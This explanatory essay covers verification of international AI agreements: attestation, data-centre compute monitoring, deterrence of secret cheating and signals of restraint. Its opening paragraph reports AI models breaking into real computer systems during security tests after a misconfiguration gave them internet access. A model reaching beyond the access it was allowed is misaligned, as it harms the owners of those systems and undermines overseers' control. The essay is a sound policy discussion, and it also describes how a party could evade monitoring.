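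Even a developer searching its own records can miss some of them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have gone online. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and these revealed a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

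A signature on each of the original 141,000 transcripts would have proved that they were genuine but would not have revealed that others were missing. An attestation of the test computers' network settings might have prevented the incidents if someone had compared it with what the models were told.

The problem is harder between rival governments, because one of them may be hiding work. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 AI chips that each draw one kilowatt. Its electricity meter reads 10 megawatts, and the declared work accounts for 9.8. The remaining 2% could be 200 chips doing secret work, but if inspectors' estimates can be off by 3%, it could also be estimation error. Meters in this building also can't detect work in a second building that the inspectors don't know about.

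Cankaya argues that knowing a country's total computing power would not be enough to verify compliance. An agreement might permit a certain model but forbid its use for secret influence campaigns, and forbidden work can use as much computing as permitted work. His design therefore captures evidence of every calculation a model makes. To catch work that bypasses the recording devices, inspectors would also monitor the building's perimeter, its cables and everyone who enters or leaves, and check for unusual radio signals or sounds from the servers.

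Each government would treat every digital chip made by the other as untrustworthy, even after inspecting it, so the design does not rely on any chip that both sides must trust. Several devices from different supply chains compute the same hashes, and the two sides compare the results. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

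Such a system could deter cheating without stopping every attempt. A government that stays in the agreement while secretly breaking it has to avoid detection every time, so its risk of being caught grows with each secret job. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the expected penalty exceeds the gain.

This deterrent has weaknesses. A government can build a copy of the monitoring system and practise against it in secret, so its first real attempt may already be skilful. If caught, it can blame a malfunction. Cankaya therefore wants rivals to agree in advance on a series of increasingly revealing disclosures to establish whether a mismatch was an error or a violation. Above all, deterrence works only if the gain from cheating is limited. A secret project could be worth almost any penalty if it produced an AI system that let its owner dominate everyone else.

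### Promises about power that nobody has yet

Some governments might start a war to stop the United States from developing AI that could threaten their survival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use AI this way, even if it could. No attestation can prove this directly, because rivals fear what a future government might choose to do.

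Costly signals are the traditional answer, but powerful AI weakens them in two ways. Patell and Guest call the first the power shift problem. Suppose dominating its rivals would be worth 1,000 to an aggressive government, and a convincing show of restraint means giving up 50. The government would give up 50 now and break its word later, so rivals learn nothing from its restraint. To deter this, the penalty for breaking the promise would have to exceed 1,000. But voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries might no longer be strong enough to do so.

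The second is the type shift problem. A signal may correctly show that today's leaders are peaceful, but those leaders can change their minds or lose office. Companies have the same problem, since the people who made a safety commitment may not be the ones who later decide whether to keep it.

Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival. These avoid both problems if they work, because a future leader's intentions matter less when the option is gone. One of their ideas is hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities. Attestation could help show that a particular machine had such hardware. To be fully reassured, a rival would also need to know that the United States had no other machines that lacked it, which is the problem of completeness again.

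Costly signals are still needed where nobody can take the option away, but they may not have to be enormous. A rival might think there is a 20% chance that AI can give one country such dominance, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 30% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival. Multiplying these gives a 3% chance of destruction. Suppose the rival would start a war to prevent any risk above 2%. If signals of restraint reduce the 30% to 10%, the total risk falls to 1%, which is too low for the rival to attack. The signals need to work only until the rival catches up or finds another way to protect itself.
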